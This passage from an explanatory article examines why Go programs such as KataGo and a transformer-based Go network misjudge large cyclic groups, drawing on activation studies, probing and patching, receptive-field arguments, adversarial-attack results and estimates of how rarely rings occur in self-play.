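Ordinary training changes a network, so the oldest and newest versions should both differ somewhat from the attacked network. Each is about a billion training steps away from it, but the newest differs much more, probably because its training included cyclic positions.

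Wang and colleagues infer that KataGo's misjudgment happens in the later layers, perhaps around layer 21. This doesn't quite follow, because training can correct an error somewhere other than where it starts. If early layers produced an inflated count, later layers could learn to discount it on large rings, and the early layers would hardly change.

### Two channels in layer 26

In layer 26, two or three individual channels differed across the entire board between the attacked network and the newest one, most clearly the channels labeled M4 and K15. A few channels in early layers also differed across the entire board, but the differences there were small.

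Next, they kept the attacked network fixed and varied the position. They used the three edited pairs described earlier and a control pair. In the control pair, the ring was already broken on both boards, and the edit affected neither the ring nor the state of the game.

| Pair of positions | Effect of the edit | Difference in M4 and K15 |
|---|---|---|
| Built by hand, ring dead | Breaks the ring | Strong |
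| From Pelrine's game, ring dead | Breaks the ring | Strong |
| From the adversary's game, ring alive | Leaves the ring one stone short | Visible but fainter |
| Control, ring already broken | None on the ring | Nothing unusual |

So breaking a ring and training on rings affect the same channels in a similar way. On an intact ring, these channels in the newest network look more like the old network's channels on a broken ring. Layer 25 has no comparable pattern. The control makes it unlikely that just any small edit to the board would produce the same effect. Together, these results are good evidence that the network carries a signal that depends on whether the ring is closed and is prominent by layer 26.

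### What the signal might mean

The signal could still be a side effect of the error. In both pairs with a dead ring, breaking the ring changes KataGo's evaluation of the whole game, so a channel that tracks who is winning would change too. Such a channel would also differ in the newest network if that network evaluates the position more accurately, and it would change little in the control, where the state of the game is the same on both boards.

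Some details fit this reading. M4 and K15 change everywhere on the board, whereas a count that travels along a ring would probably appear mainly on the ring's stones. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* found that a similar network, Leela Zero's, stores its prediction of the winner in checkerboard patterns across the board. The sign of M4's and K15's activations also depends on whose turn it is, as it would for a channel that records how well the player to move is doing, but a channel that distinguishes that player's ring from the opponent's would change sign too.

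The living ring is harder to explain this way, because M4 and K15 changed even though the predicted winner didn't. But KataGo's estimate of the score or its chance of winning could still have shifted. A better control would be a pair of positions with no ring, where a small edit reverses who is winning. If M4 and K15 changed there too, they would probably be tracking the game's result rather than the ring.

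Wang and colleagues warn that the channels in layer 26 may not be the root cause, since the versions of the network start to differ several layers earlier. They consider these channels a good place to look further because the problem seems to affect them most.

Nothing in the study shows that the network keeps a running count around a ring. The researchers looked for channels that changed across the whole board, a search that could easily miss such a count. If a channel changed only on the sixteen stones of a small ring, averaging over all 361 points would shrink the change to less than a twentieth of its size. The late appearance of the signal is also inconclusive, because counting around a large ring would take many layers, but so would any other judgement that depends on distant stones.

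The evidence is also limited. The study used four pairs of positions, two of them from the same game, and the researchers didn't test whether altering a channel would change KataGo's evaluation.

### What other Go networks contain

One way to find out whether activations contain a particular piece of information is to train a linear probe on them. The probe is a very simple classifier that computes a score for each possible answer $k$:

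$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

Here $g$ is the list of activations and $w_k$ is a list of weights learned from examples. The probe predicts the answer with the highest score. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example from Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, where the possible answers are how many targets are still empty. The same method could distinguish groups with no eyes, one eye, or two or more.

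In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) trained probes on ELF OpenGo, one of the programs that misjudge rings, and on a weaker network that had learned by imitating recorded games. The probes predicted whether a position contained eyes, cuts, ladders or walls of stones, which the researchers had labeled using simple rules. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, the probes averaged 0.98 for ELF OpenGo and 0.96 for the other network. The probes worked best on early layers.

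The researchers also tried to predict which Go terms human commentators would use about a position. For the word "eye", the score on ELF OpenGo was only 0.73, though commentators often don't mention obvious eyes.

Information about eyes seems easy to find in ELF OpenGo's early layers. But a probe for whether a pattern is present doesn't show how many eyes the network assigns to each group. The network could detect every eye correctly and still make a mistake when it combines them around a ring.

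Tomlin and colleagues also note that probing is correlational, since a network may contain information that it doesn't use. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction and describes a stronger test, in which researchers change the network's internal state but not its input and see whether its predicted moves change accordingly.

For *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Haoxing Du studied how Leela Zero handles ladders, which normally end in capture unless the fleeing group has a friendly stone in its path, called a ladder breaker. In 50 pairs of boards, Leela Zero typically gave the move that continues the attack a probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. Du then used activation patching, running the network on boards without a breaker but replacing some of its activations with those from the matching boards with one.

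Replacing a single channel in the first five layers (1,805 numbers) produced 79.9% of the effect of adding a real breaker. Replacing the next most important channel produced 15.7%.

Du also found that some channels appeared to play out the ladder across the board, but patching showed that they weren't responsible for the network's judgement. Even the channel with the large effect didn't detect ladders as such, because its activations barely changed when she moved a stone so that there was no ladder. Similarly, M4 and K15 stand out in the plots, but we can't tell whether they affect KataGo's evaluation without a patching experiment.

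Hans Gundlach and Alok Singh began a related study of how Leela Zero rescues a group with one liberty left. Du recommended focusing on cases where playing on that liberty would give the group three liberties. To recognise such a move, the network has to determine which stones belong to the group and how many liberties they would have, whatever the group's shape. Du thought understanding this might explain the cyclic attack. The work remained preliminary, and it is probably the unfinished attempt at liberty counting that she mentioned in the discussion of Wu's hypothesis.

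More recent studies of game-playing networks have often focused on chess, as in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) and *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) concerns Go, but it tests a language model's answers, not the activations of a program like KataGo. The model had to recognise atari, the threat to capture a group on the next move, on nearly identical boards, and it was less accurate when the groups were larger. This may not hold for KataGo, but it is a good reason to keep group size fixed when testing the effect of a ring.

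### How to test for double counting

A direct test could start by training probes at every layer of KataGo's network to predict a group's number of eyes. The training examples should be ordinary groups without large rings, because probes trained on correctly labelled rings might learn to correct the network's error and so hide it.

Researchers could then apply the probes to rings of increasing size, each with exactly one eye, and to copies of the same boards with the ring broken. If Wu is right, the probes should detect one eye in the early layers and two or more in later ones. This change should occur in deeper layers for larger rings, because the count takes longer to travel around the ring, and shouldn't happen on broken rings. If the probes keep detecting one eye while KataGo still rates the ring as safe, the eye version of double counting is probably wrong.

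The same probes could test another of Wu's ideas. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, he says people aren't entirely sure why networks misjudge rings, and he describes the rule of thumb that an eye is usually false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it. The rule fails for two-headed dragons, so a network that relied on it would count too few eyes on them, whereas double counting would give too many.

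Leela Zero would be a better network than KataGo to probe for liberties, because KataGo's input includes liberty counts and a probe could succeed just by recovering them.

Probes alone wouldn't show that a wrong count causes the wrong evaluation. For that, researchers could run the network on a closed ring and patch in activations from the broken one. Du's measure of the effect, adapted to rings, would be

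$$E = \frac{v_{\text{patched}} - v_{\text{closed}}}{v_{\text{broken}} - v_{\text{closed}}}$$

where $v$ is the network's estimate of how safe the ring is. KataGo's prediction of who will own each point would serve well for this. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses it to map control of the board, on a scale from +1 for Black to −1 for White. Averaged over a black ring's stones, it gives an estimate for that group alone, which can change even when the predicted winner doesn't. Suppose the average is +0.9 for the closed ring, −0.7 for the broken one and +0.1 after patching. Then $E$ is 0.5, so the patch has removed half of the error.

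M4 and K15 are the obvious channels to patch first. If $E$ is close to zero, they contribute little to the error. If $E$ is close to one, replacing them is enough to correct the evaluation, but this wouldn't show double counting, because replacing a channel that stores the final verdict would have the same effect.

A more specific test would change only the part of the activations that the probe uses to read the number of eyes. Researchers would take a dead ring with one eye and lower the reading at its stones from two to one. If KataGo then rated the ring as dead, while random changes of the same size made no difference, the inflated count would be a cause of the error. They could also raise the reading from one to two on an ordinary dead group with one eye and see whether KataGo begins to rate the group as safe.

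## Whether convolutions see too small an area

Double counting assumes that information travels all the way round a ring. In a convolutional network, however, information about one side of a large ring might never reach the other, so the network would have to judge the group from only part of it. Wu's explanation also attributes the error to convolution, but in his account the information arrives and the network combines it wrongly. Training could in principle teach the network a better way to combine the information, but if the information never arrives, no number of examples would teach it to judge every large ring.

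### How far information can travel

The receptive field of a point at a given layer is the part of the board that can affect the value computed there. Each 3×3 convolution extends the field by one point in every direction, diagonals included, so after $n$ layers it is a square with sides of $2n+1$ points. Opposite edges of a 19×19 board are 18 points apart, so 18 layers are enough for information from any point to reach every other.

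The convolutions in the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked have a total reach of 82 points, more than four times what the board requires. In the design that *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* describes, the network starts with a 5×5 convolution, which reaches two points, and continues with blocks that each contain two 3×3 convolutions. The attacked network has 40 of these blocks, and each of their 80 convolutions adds one point of reach. Two or three blocks in the published design also use global pooling.

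A ring is also compact for its number of stones. A ring around the border of a 6×6 square has 20 stones, but any two of them are at most five rows and five columns apart, so after five layers the numbers at every stone can depend on the whole ring. If information instead travels from stone to stone around the ring, as in double counting, a lap takes 20 layers, and 80 layers allow four laps. It could have completed a lap by about layer 21, where the networks trained on rings began to stand out from the others.

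KataGo's input supplies some facts about a group directly, so convolutions don't have to carry them across the board. It marks every stone whose group has exactly one, two or three liberties, however far away those liberties are. When KataGo loses a cyclic group, its estimated chance of winning often collapses only one move before the capture. The attacker can fill only one liberty per move, so the group must already have been down to its last few liberties by then, and the input had marked all of its stones. KataGo still predicted a win, so distance can't be the reason it failed to account for the shortage of liberties.

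### Why distant points count for less

A point can lie inside the receptive field and still have very little influence. For example, in a single row of the board, each layer might combine a point with its neighbour on either side. After three layers, seven routes lead from a point back to itself, but only one leads there from a point three steps away. After 18 layers, only one of about 387 million routes comes from the far end of the row.

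Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, worked out what this means for deep networks. In the simplest case, where all the weights are equal, influence falls off from the centre in a bell curve. For $n$ layers that each read a $k \times k$ square, its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

With 80 layers of 3×3 convolutions, the spread is 7.3 points. A point ten steps away in the same row would have about 39% as much influence as the central point, and one 18 steps away about 5%. Doubling the spread takes four times as many layers.

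Real networks show the same pattern. Luo and colleagues trained a 17-block network to classify images 32 pixels wide. Its theoretical receptive field was 74×74 pixels, yet the area that noticeably influenced the output didn't fill the image even after training. They also found that skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, shrink this area because some information passes through without spreading. KataGo has a skip connection in every block.

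The far side of a very large ring may therefore have only a weak influence by default. Wu's tests also suggest that convolutions alone convey whole-board information poorly, since KataGo took 1.6 times as long to reach the same strength without global pooling. But the formula assumes equal or random weights and ignores the edges of the board. Training can strengthen the connections that carry useful information. Luo and colleagues trained a second network on street scenes, and its effective field grew during training from about 100 pixels across to almost 150. Leela Zero also learned to use distant information. In Haoxing Du's experiment, a single stone in the path of a ladder made it abandon the attack.

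### Broken rings need more reach

The edited positions are a better test than the formula, because breaking a ring makes the distances along it longer. On a closed ring of 20 stones, information following the stones travels at most ten steps, since it can go either way round. If an enemy stone replaces one of them, the other 19 form a chain whose ends are 18 steps apart. A network that misjudged closed rings because the far stones were out of reach should do at least as badly on broken ones, but Wu found that the error went away when he broke the ring.

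Limited reach also doesn't clearly explain why the network overrates rings. If the network missed the far side of a group, it would miss the liberties and eyes there and might well underrate the group. It would also miss enemy stones there, which could make it overrate the group. Neither effect should depend on whether one particular stone closes the ring.

The activations also suggest that information from one part of the ring reaches the rest. When Wang and colleagues changed one stone in the ring, two channels in layer 26 changed across the whole board. The effect of that stone had therefore reached every point by that layer, whether through convolutions or through global pooling.

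### Could training only move the weak spot?

In a comment under *Go has been un-solved*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that the weakness could be a basic limitation of convolutional networks. Such a network might be unable to recognise rings in general, because its receptive field grows too slowly or because of some other quirk of convolution, and still learn to beat a particular attacker. If the attacker builds rings in the top left corner, the network learns to avoid rings there. If the attacker then switches to the top right, the network learns to avoid rings in that corner but forgets about the top left. This cycle could continue forever. Branwen argues that the network can't avoid rings everywhere, because nobody can win at Go that way.

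The example doesn't fit KataGo well if taken literally. A convolution applies the same formula at every point, so much of what the network learns about one corner should carry over to the others. KataGo also averages its move probabilities over rotated and reflected copies of the board. But the argument works equally well if different kinds of ring replace the corners, and later attacks did use different kinds. After KataGo had trained on cyclic positions, Tseng and colleagues beat it with a larger, oblong ring. In another experiment of theirs, successive adversaries varied the ring's size and position, and especially the small group inside it.

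The forgetting that Branwen describes didn't occur in that experiment. With at least a little search, each newly trained victim could typically beat all the earlier adversaries as well as the latest one. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which still contained games from every earlier round, so a network trained without those games might have forgotten. Even if the weakness did keep shifting, that would be little evidence that the network sees too small an area, because a network that receives all the information but combines it wrongly could also learn a separate correction for each kind of ring.

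### Larger kernels and added attention

The researchers who developed the attack thought convolution might be involved. A convolution applies a set of weights, called a kernel, to a square of points, and a larger kernel covers more than one point in each direction from the center. The researchers had already trained convolutional networks with larger kernels, but the problem didn't improve.

This counts only weakly against limited reach, because the researchers trained on existing KataGo games instead of generating new ones. Those games contain hardly any large rings, so a network with a longer reach had no more opportunity than KataGo to learn to judge them. The researchers also noted that a network with larger kernels might still favour nearby information. Branwen wouldn't have expected larger kernels to fix the problem anyway, except perhaps by forcing attackers to build larger rings.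 He suggested looking at other settings, such as the stride, which is how far a convolution moves between readings. As a precedent, he mentioned the checkerboard patterns that some networks produce when they enlarge images. KataGo's blocks keep the board at full size throughout, so that fault seems unlikely.

The best evidence that convolutions see too small an area comes from *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju and colleagues, 2024). The paper compares a network of ten convolutional blocks with one in which three of the ten blocks use attention. Both networks learned from a million games between strong human players. Both then played the original cyclic adversary from 24 positions that already contained rings. The convolutional network lost 70% of its games, and the mixed network lost 24%.

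Longer reach may have helped, especially as ten blocks is only a quarter of the depth of the KataGo network. But attention also lets a network compare distant stones directly instead of relaying totals from neighbour to neighbour, the step where double counting would arise, so the result fits either explanation. The mixed network was also the stronger player overall, but it still handled rings poorly. When Ju and colleagues tested how well each network predicted who would own the stones, the mean squared error fell from 2.58 to 1.07 with the mixed network, which is still slightly worse than the score of 1 a network would get by predicting that every point was undecided.

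If the networks erred because they see too small an area, deeper networks should resist the attack better than shallow ones. The finished adversary did well against KataGo networks with 20 and 40 blocks when they played without search, but much worse against an early network with six. Pelrine attributed the early network's results to its habit of making defensive moves, so they don't show that depth makes the error worse, but they give no sign that depth helps either.

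### Smaller boards

A limited field of view should matter less on a small board, where rings have to be smaller. The original cyclic adversary was trained on boards from 7×7 to 19×19, so Wang and colleagues tested it on each size against KataGo with 8,192 visits. It built rings only on boards of 12×12 and larger, and it won only on those sizes.

The arithmetic doesn't explain why 12×12 in particular would matter, even though this looks like a limit on reach. KataGo's convolutions can reach across the largest board several times over, and the bell curve doesn't drop sharply at 12×12.

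Lack of room is a simpler explanation. A 6×6 ring enclosed by enemy stones fills an 8×8 square, which is 18% of a 19×19 board but 53% of an 11×11 board, and the enclosing stones also need space to survive. Search is also more effective on a small board because each position has fewer legal moves, so the same number of visits covers more of the possible continuations. KataGo might therefore find the danger in time even if its network misjudged the ring as badly as it does on a 19×19 board.

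The adversary also had little practice on small boards. Sizes below 12×12 made up 11% of its training games, compared with 35% for the full-size board. But practice can't be the whole explanation, since 12×12 boards made up only 4%, the same share as 9×9 boards, where it never won.

A more direct test would place finished rings on small boards and run KataGo's network on them without search. If the convolutions see too small an area, the error should depend on the size of the ring and stay the same as the board grows. The error can occur on small boards, since the vision transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained misjudges rings even on 11×11 boards.

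### A much smaller network that exploits rings

The adversary's network is convolutional too. It has six blocks and 96 numbers per point, compared with 40 blocks and 256 numbers in the KataGo network it beat, and each evaluation takes about a fiftieth of the computation. It learned the cyclic attack even though its convolutions reach only 14 points, which is too few to carry information from one edge of a 19×19 board to the other.

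The adversary may judge rings less accurately than this suggests. Its value head learned to predict who would win against KataGo, so it could succeed by recognising positions that KataGo misjudges, without counting a ring's liberties accurately. Search also helped the adversary, and Wang and colleagues suggest that it may sometimes misjudge rings itself. But it still had to distinguish promising rings from hopeless ones well enough to win almost every game, and the short reach of its convolutions didn't prevent that, given enough training on games that rings decided.

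KataGo's 40-block network also judged some cyclic positions better after training on them, with no change to how far its convolutions reach. It is therefore very unlikely that information from the far side never arrives in a network this deep. It is still plausible that distant information arrives faintly and takes many layers to combine, which would make an accurate method harder to learn. This is compatible with Wu's explanation, in which the information also arrives but the network fails to combine it correctly.

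## The vision-transformer test

Even if information from the whole ring reaches every stone in KataGo's network, the way convolutions combine that information could still cause the error. Tseng and colleagues tested this by building a strong Go program with a transformer backbone and checking whether the cyclic attack still worked.

### The transformer and its control

Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's backbone but kept its inputs, output layers and training method. The input consists of 22 yes-or-no facts about each point, such as whether it holds a stone or might be part of a ladder, and 19 numbers describing the whole game, such as which rules apply. The researchers copied the 19 game-wide numbers to every point and added an empty row and column to the 19×19 board so that it would divide evenly into two-by-two patches. The network stores 384 numbers for each patch in the resulting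 ten-by-ten grid.

The patches pass through 16 attention layers. The network then turns each patch's numbers back into a separate list for each board point and feeds them to KataGo's usual policy head, value head and other outputs.

Training began with a 4-layer transformer, which could play games against itself quickly, followed by 8-layer and 16-layer versions. Each larger network learned first from the recorded games of the smaller ones, then from games against itself. Earlier transformers for Go had learned from games by humans or convolutional programs. None of the training games for this transformer were by a convolutional program, so it can't have acquired the weakness by imitating one.

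The researchers also trained a small convolutional network as a control, using much the same settings. The table compares both networks with the KataGo network that the original cyclic adversary beat. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a GPU-day is one day of computing on a single Nvidia V100 chip.

| | Transformer | Control | KataGo, mid-2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers or blocks | 16 | 10 | 40 |
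| Parameters | 29 million | 3 million | 47 million |
| Estimated training cost in GPU-days | 563 | 121 | 21,681 |

The control was about as strong as the 8-layer transformer, which had five times as many parameters. The 16-layer transformer was stronger than both, but transformers of this kind seem to learn Go less efficiently than convolutional networks.

### Playing strength

Tseng and colleagues played the transformer against several KataGo networks and used the results to estimate its Elo rating. A player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent should win about 64% of their games. The transformer's estimated rating was 3,863 at 32,768 visits and 3,974 at 65,536 visits. The highest rating any human had reached by May 2024 was 3,877.

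Results against human players were roughly consistent with this. Using 65,536 visits and a faster but slightly weaker form of search, the program played 1,000 ranked games on KGS and rose to ninth place, though strong professionals rarely play there. The researchers also paid two professionals to play it. It beat Yilun Yang (7 dan) by 12 points and split two games with Ryan Li (4 dan). Li won the first after the program mishandled a difficult opening pattern, then lost the second, in which he had agreed to avoid that pattern.

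The transformer needs several hundred times as many visits as KataGo's mid-2022 network to play this well. Without search, it is much weaker than KataGo's network, and some of its mistakes on rings could be due to that general weakness.

### The attacks

The original cyclic adversary had trained only against KataGo. With no further training, it won 2.5% of its games against the transformer playing at 512 visits. Wang and colleagues had recorded similar win rates against ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, although those programs searched far more.

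A player as weak as this adversary should never win, so even a 2.5% win rate matters. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, shows eight of the games, four wins and four losses. The adversary lost by 261.5 to 337.5 points on a board with only 361 points, and won by 86.5 to 130.5 points, as expected of a player that either captures something very large or loses almost everything.

The researchers then trained the adversary further against the transformer, doubling the transformer's visits from one up to 2,048. The new version won 78% of its games against the transformer at 65,536 visits, 32 times the maximum used in training. It tends to build a small group in the centre and fill most of the board with stones.

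In one game on the website, the adversary had its central group in place by move 49, and the transformer completed a ring around it at move 248. Seven moves later, the transformer captured the group inside, which would normally save the ring. But the adversary played back into the empty space and built another group there. By move 283 the transformer could no longer save the ring, and the adversary captured it at move 335.

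The extra training alone took 409 GPU-days, almost three quarters of the computation used to train the transformer, whereas the original adversary used about a tenth as much computation as KataGo. With that budget, someone could perhaps have trained an ordinary Go program to beat the transformer, so the 78% win rate isn't much evidence of how easy transformers are to exploit. But the adversary won by capturing rings, which is relevant to the cause of the error. It still played badly otherwise. In ten randomly chosen games, it lost three, each by 100 points or more.

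The retrained adversary also did well against the convolutional control, which it hadn't trained against, so the fault it found isn't limited to transformers.

Pelrine, playing without computer help, also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits. He found this the easiest of his attacks on the programs in the study. He set up a loosely surrounded square group, copying a shape from the original adversary's wins, and gave the stones around the ring plenty of liberties so that the transformer would have to detect the danger early. The transformer's position was lost after move 208, and it resigned at move 244.

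### The weakness during training

Tseng and colleagues also ran both adversaries against versions of the transformer saved at different stages of training. The weakness appeared early and showed no sign of fading. As the transformer became stronger at ordinary Go, it lost to the original adversary more often, and so did the control.

A larger transformer then replaced the smaller one, starting from random weights, and at first the adversaries won less often against it. But their win rates rose again quickly while it was still learning from recorded games, before it had played any of its own. The larger network had the capacity to learn a better way of judging rings from those games but didn't. It may have learned part of the error from the smaller network, however, because training also taught its policy head to copy that network's search results, including the mistakes.

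The control became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength than the transformer did. Tseng and colleagues take this as a sign that transformers may be slightly more robust than convolutional networks of equal strength. Alternatively, the control may play more like KataGo and so fall for traps designed for it more readily. Win rates can't distinguish these explanations, because a program must both build the ring and misjudge it to lose this way, and a higher loss rate could come from either step.

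### A ring on an 11×11 board

An edited pair of positions avoids that problem. Tseng and colleagues built a position by hand on an 11×11 board in which Black is winning and one group forms a ring. They then changed a single stone to break the ring. Black is winning in both positions, so White's chance should be low in both. The transformer's estimates, averaged over ten trials for the two results at 512 visits, were:

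| Position | Visits | White's estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Ring intact | 512 | 79.9% |
| Ring broken | 512 | 1.7% |
| Ring intact | 2,048 | 6.5% |

One stone changes the estimate by 78 percentage points at 512 visits. Overrating the white ring would produce this pattern, and KataGo's evaluation changed similarly when Wang and colleagues broke rings on the full-size board. The pair of positions can't show how often the transformer makes the mistake, because the researchers were looking for a position it would misjudge. But the pair links the mistake to the ring rather than to the transformer's general weakness, since the same network with the same amount of search evaluates the almost identical position correctly.

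At 2,048 visits the transformer judges the ring correctly, probably because a search of that size on a small board reaches the capture. The network's own evaluation of the ring may be just as wrong as before. Testing it at one visit would show how much of the correction comes from search.

The retrained adversary beat the transformer on boards as small as 13×13, much as the original adversary beat KataGo on 12×12 boards. If the transformer lost because 16 layers are too few to analyse a group spread across the board, it should do much better on small boards, where everything is closer together. Tseng and colleagues conclude that a few more layers wouldn't help, though they leave open that a much deeper transformer might.

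### What the experiment rules out

The results are strong evidence against the idea that the networks misjudge cyclic groups because they use information from too small an area of the board. Every patch in the transformer can use information from the whole board in the first layer, but the transformer still misjudges a cyclic group on a board with a third as many points as the full-size one.

Tseng and colleagues conclude more broadly that convolutional architectures don't cause the weakness. They suspect self-play instead. A program that plays only against an opponent with its own strength and habits may learn a way of judging groups that fails on rings, and never face an opponent that exploits the error. But the experiment directly shows only that a network can misjudge rings without a convolutional backbone. Convolution might still contribute to KataGo's error if each architecture has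 learned its own faulty shortcut and the shortcuts happen to fail on the same positions.

The attacks transfer in both directions, from KataGo to the transformer and from the transformer to the control, which makes a shared fault more plausible. However, an attack needs only an opponent that builds cyclic groups and overrates them, so the same attack could work on one network that counts an eye twice and another that doesn't notice the group is surrounded.

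A transformer could even double count in the way Wu describes. Attention lets a patch take information from distant patches, but training might lead it to use mostly its neighbours. A ring around the border of a 6×6 square passes through eight to twelve patches, depending on how it lines up with the grid. A count that moved one patch per layer could therefore go all the way round within the transformer's 16 layers. Nobody has looked for such a count in this network, so the experiment neither confirms nor refutes double counting.

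Before anyone had run the test, Wu said he had no idea whether a transformer would do better. He found it easier to see why a convolutional network would have this fault, but he didn't rule it out for others. In *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, the discussion in which he proposed double counting, he argued partly that large rings are too rare for an accurate method to be worth learning, which would also apply to a transformer. The result weakens the other part of his explanation, that convolution makes the faulty method the natural one to learn.

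The transformer shares KataGo's hand-coded inputs and output layers as well as its training method, so the inputs or output layers could in principle cause the error. The inputs are an unlikely cause, because Leela Zero misjudges rings without receiving liberty counts. The output layers are harder to rule out. They turn a description of each point into an evaluation of the game, and a network could describe a ring accurately but still evaluate the game incorrectly. But the other affected programs have their own output layers, so a flaw in KataGo's design would explain their errors only if their output layers had a similar flaw.

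### More training and newer transformers

Nothing suggests that more ordinary training would have removed the transformer's error, although it had received only about one thirty-ninth as much training as KataGo's network. It could still get stronger, since further training added an estimated 100 Elo points, and a separate transformer of the same size that learned from KataGo's games was an estimated 277 points stronger at 300 visits. But the original transformer became easier to exploit as it improved, and KataGo had the same weakness after all its extra training.

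Much stronger transformers now exist. KataGo released its transformer-based network in 2026, and AI Sensei switched to it, reporting significantly stronger analysis at about the same speed, with fewer misreadings in complicated fights. This reverses the disadvantage Tseng and colleagues found in 2024, but AI Sensei sells the analysis and gives no figures to support its report.

The announcement doesn't mention cyclic groups, so the reduction in misreadings may or may not extend to them. Even if the new network judges them well, the architecture may not be the reason, because KataGo's developers began adding cyclic positions to its training in December 2022. A fair comparison would train a transformer and a convolutional network of similar strength on the same games, excluding the added positions, and test both without search on the same edited pairs.

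### Can a transformer learn what is connected?

To judge a ring, a network has to work out which stones belong to the same group, however far apart they are. Mathematicians call this problem graph connectivity. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines, and the task is to decide whether a path along the lines connects two given points. In a group of stones, the stones are the points, and lines join neighbouring stones.

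*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers can solve this problem for graphs with a diameter of up to $3^L$. The diameter is the distance between the two connected points that are farthest apart, measured along the shortest route. Six layers give a limit of 729, more than the 361 points on a Go board. The theorem doesn't cover a network that has to find groups in patches of a board, but it suggests that 16 layers are enough in principle to trace a very long group.

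Ye and colleagues found that whether a transformer learns this solution in training depends on the examples. Graphs within the limit push the network towards the correct method, while graphs beyond it encourage a shortcut based on how many lines meet at each point. When they kept the training graphs within the limit, both the simplified transformer and a standard one learned the correct method.

So the same architecture can learn either a real solution or a shortcut, depending on its training data. But their result doesn't predict the error in Go, because groups on a Go board are well within the limit, which in their setting favours the correct method. The training task is probably the more relevant difference. Their transformers trained directly on connectivity, whereas a Go network trains to predict moves and results, which it can do well in ordinary games with a method that fails on rings.

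Their correct method also shows why knowing what is connected isn't enough. It is equivalent to calculating powers of the adjacency matrix $A$, a table with a 1 wherever two points are joined and a 0 elsewhere. Multiplying the table by itself counts routes:

$$(A^k)_{ij} = \text{the number of routes of exactly } k \text{ steps from } i \text{ to } j$$

On the sixteen-stone ring from earlier, two eight-step routes connect opposite stones, one in each direction, so the entry is 2. If an enemy stone replaces a stone on either route, the entry falls to 1. Connectivity depends only on whether the entry is above zero, but a network that used these entries to add up liberties would count those beside the opposite stone twice. This is only an illustration, and Ye and colleagues didn't study Go, but it shows that an overcount on rings can arise from a calculation that transformers can learn.

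### Mixing convolution and attention

The experiment by Ju and colleagues suggests that attention can still help. Their mixed network, ResTNet, starts with three convolutional blocks, then alternates single attention blocks with pairs of convolutional blocks, ending with an attention block. It treats every point as its own patch, so it keeps finer detail than the transformer, which uses two-by-two patches.

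They chose this pattern after training small networks by self-play on 9×9 boards and testing them against four KataGo networks, with equal thinking time for both sides. A network with only attention blocks won 40% of its games, one with only convolutional blocks won 55%, and the best mixture won 61%. The all-attention network took more than twice as long as the convolutional one to evaluate a position, which probably explains some of the gap. Putting attention blocks first also worked badly, and Ju and colleagues think a network needs to pick out local patterns before it relates distant ones.

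The mixed network's much better results against the original cyclic adversary are unlikely to be luck, since each network played 720 games. But Tseng and colleagues retrained the adversary against their transformer, and nobody did the same for the mixed network. A determined attacker could probably beat the mixed network much more often than the 24% of games it lost in this test.

Attention seems to help with distant relationships in general, so the improvement may have little to do with rings specifically. When Ju and colleagues also tried to predict the outcome of a ladder from each network's activations, accuracy was 59% with the convolutional network and 80% with the mixed one. A ladder isn't a ring, but it can run across the whole board. In one game, part of an attention layer also concentrated on white stones scattered across the board that stayed alive to the end. A network needs this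 kind of information to judge a surrounded group, although a single chosen example can't show how the network uses it.

The full-size convolutional network in this comparison learned from human games and never played itself, yet it tended to favour the wrong player when predicting who owns the rings, as KataGo does. This is evidence against self-play as the sole cause of the mistake. The network's error of 2.58 is what it would get by rating every dead black ring at about +0.6, when the correct answer is −1.

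The error therefore requires neither self-play nor convolution, though either could still make it worse. The network trained on human games could not have developed habits that work only against itself, but like the others, it may have had too few examples to learn from, if strong human players rarely build large rings that decide the game.

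## How rarely self-play produces cyclic groups

Ju and colleagues' convolutional network overrated rings after learning only from human games, so self-play isn't needed to produce the error. But large rings in real danger may almost never occur in either human games or self-play, which would give a network little practice in judging them. Self-play could also preserve the error in a way that human games wouldn't, because the same network plays both sides. If it overrates its own ring, its opponent overrates that ring too and may never attack it.

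### How rare the rings are

In 2023, Wu estimated that large rings probably occur naturally in less than 0.1% of games, excluding rings that are strong or alive for some other reason. He based this on professional play, where, as far as he could tell, a notable case comes up only every few years and usually makes Go news. His estimate is an informed guess, and KataGo may form rings more or less often than professionals do.

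KataGo's training gives the estimate some support. In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with rings, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. Within two months, the network's judgement of many such positions had changed dramatically. Wu concluded that rings must previously have been much rarer than that. If 0.1% of ordinary games had already contained an endangered ring, adding another 0.08% wouldn't have doubled the share, and such a large change would be surprising. However, he picked the first positions by hand, so the network may have learned more from each of them than from a ring that arose by chance.

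Nobody appears to have published a count of the cyclic groups in self-play games. KataGo's self-play records are public, and a simple program could find the cyclic groups in them. Deciding which of those groups were in danger would be harder, because researchers couldn't rely on KataGo's evaluation.

Even at these rates, KataGo's training included far more rings than any person will ever see. At one game in a thousand, about 57,000 of the roughly 57 million games behind its mid-2022 network would contain an endangered ring, and at one in ten thousand, about 5,700 would. But at any given time, KataGo samples only from a window of recent positions, which by mid-2022 held about 68 million of the 2.9 billion recorded, according to figures from Tseng and colleagues. That window is equivalent to about 1.3 million games, of which about 1,300 would contain an endangered ring at the higher rate and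 130 at the lower.

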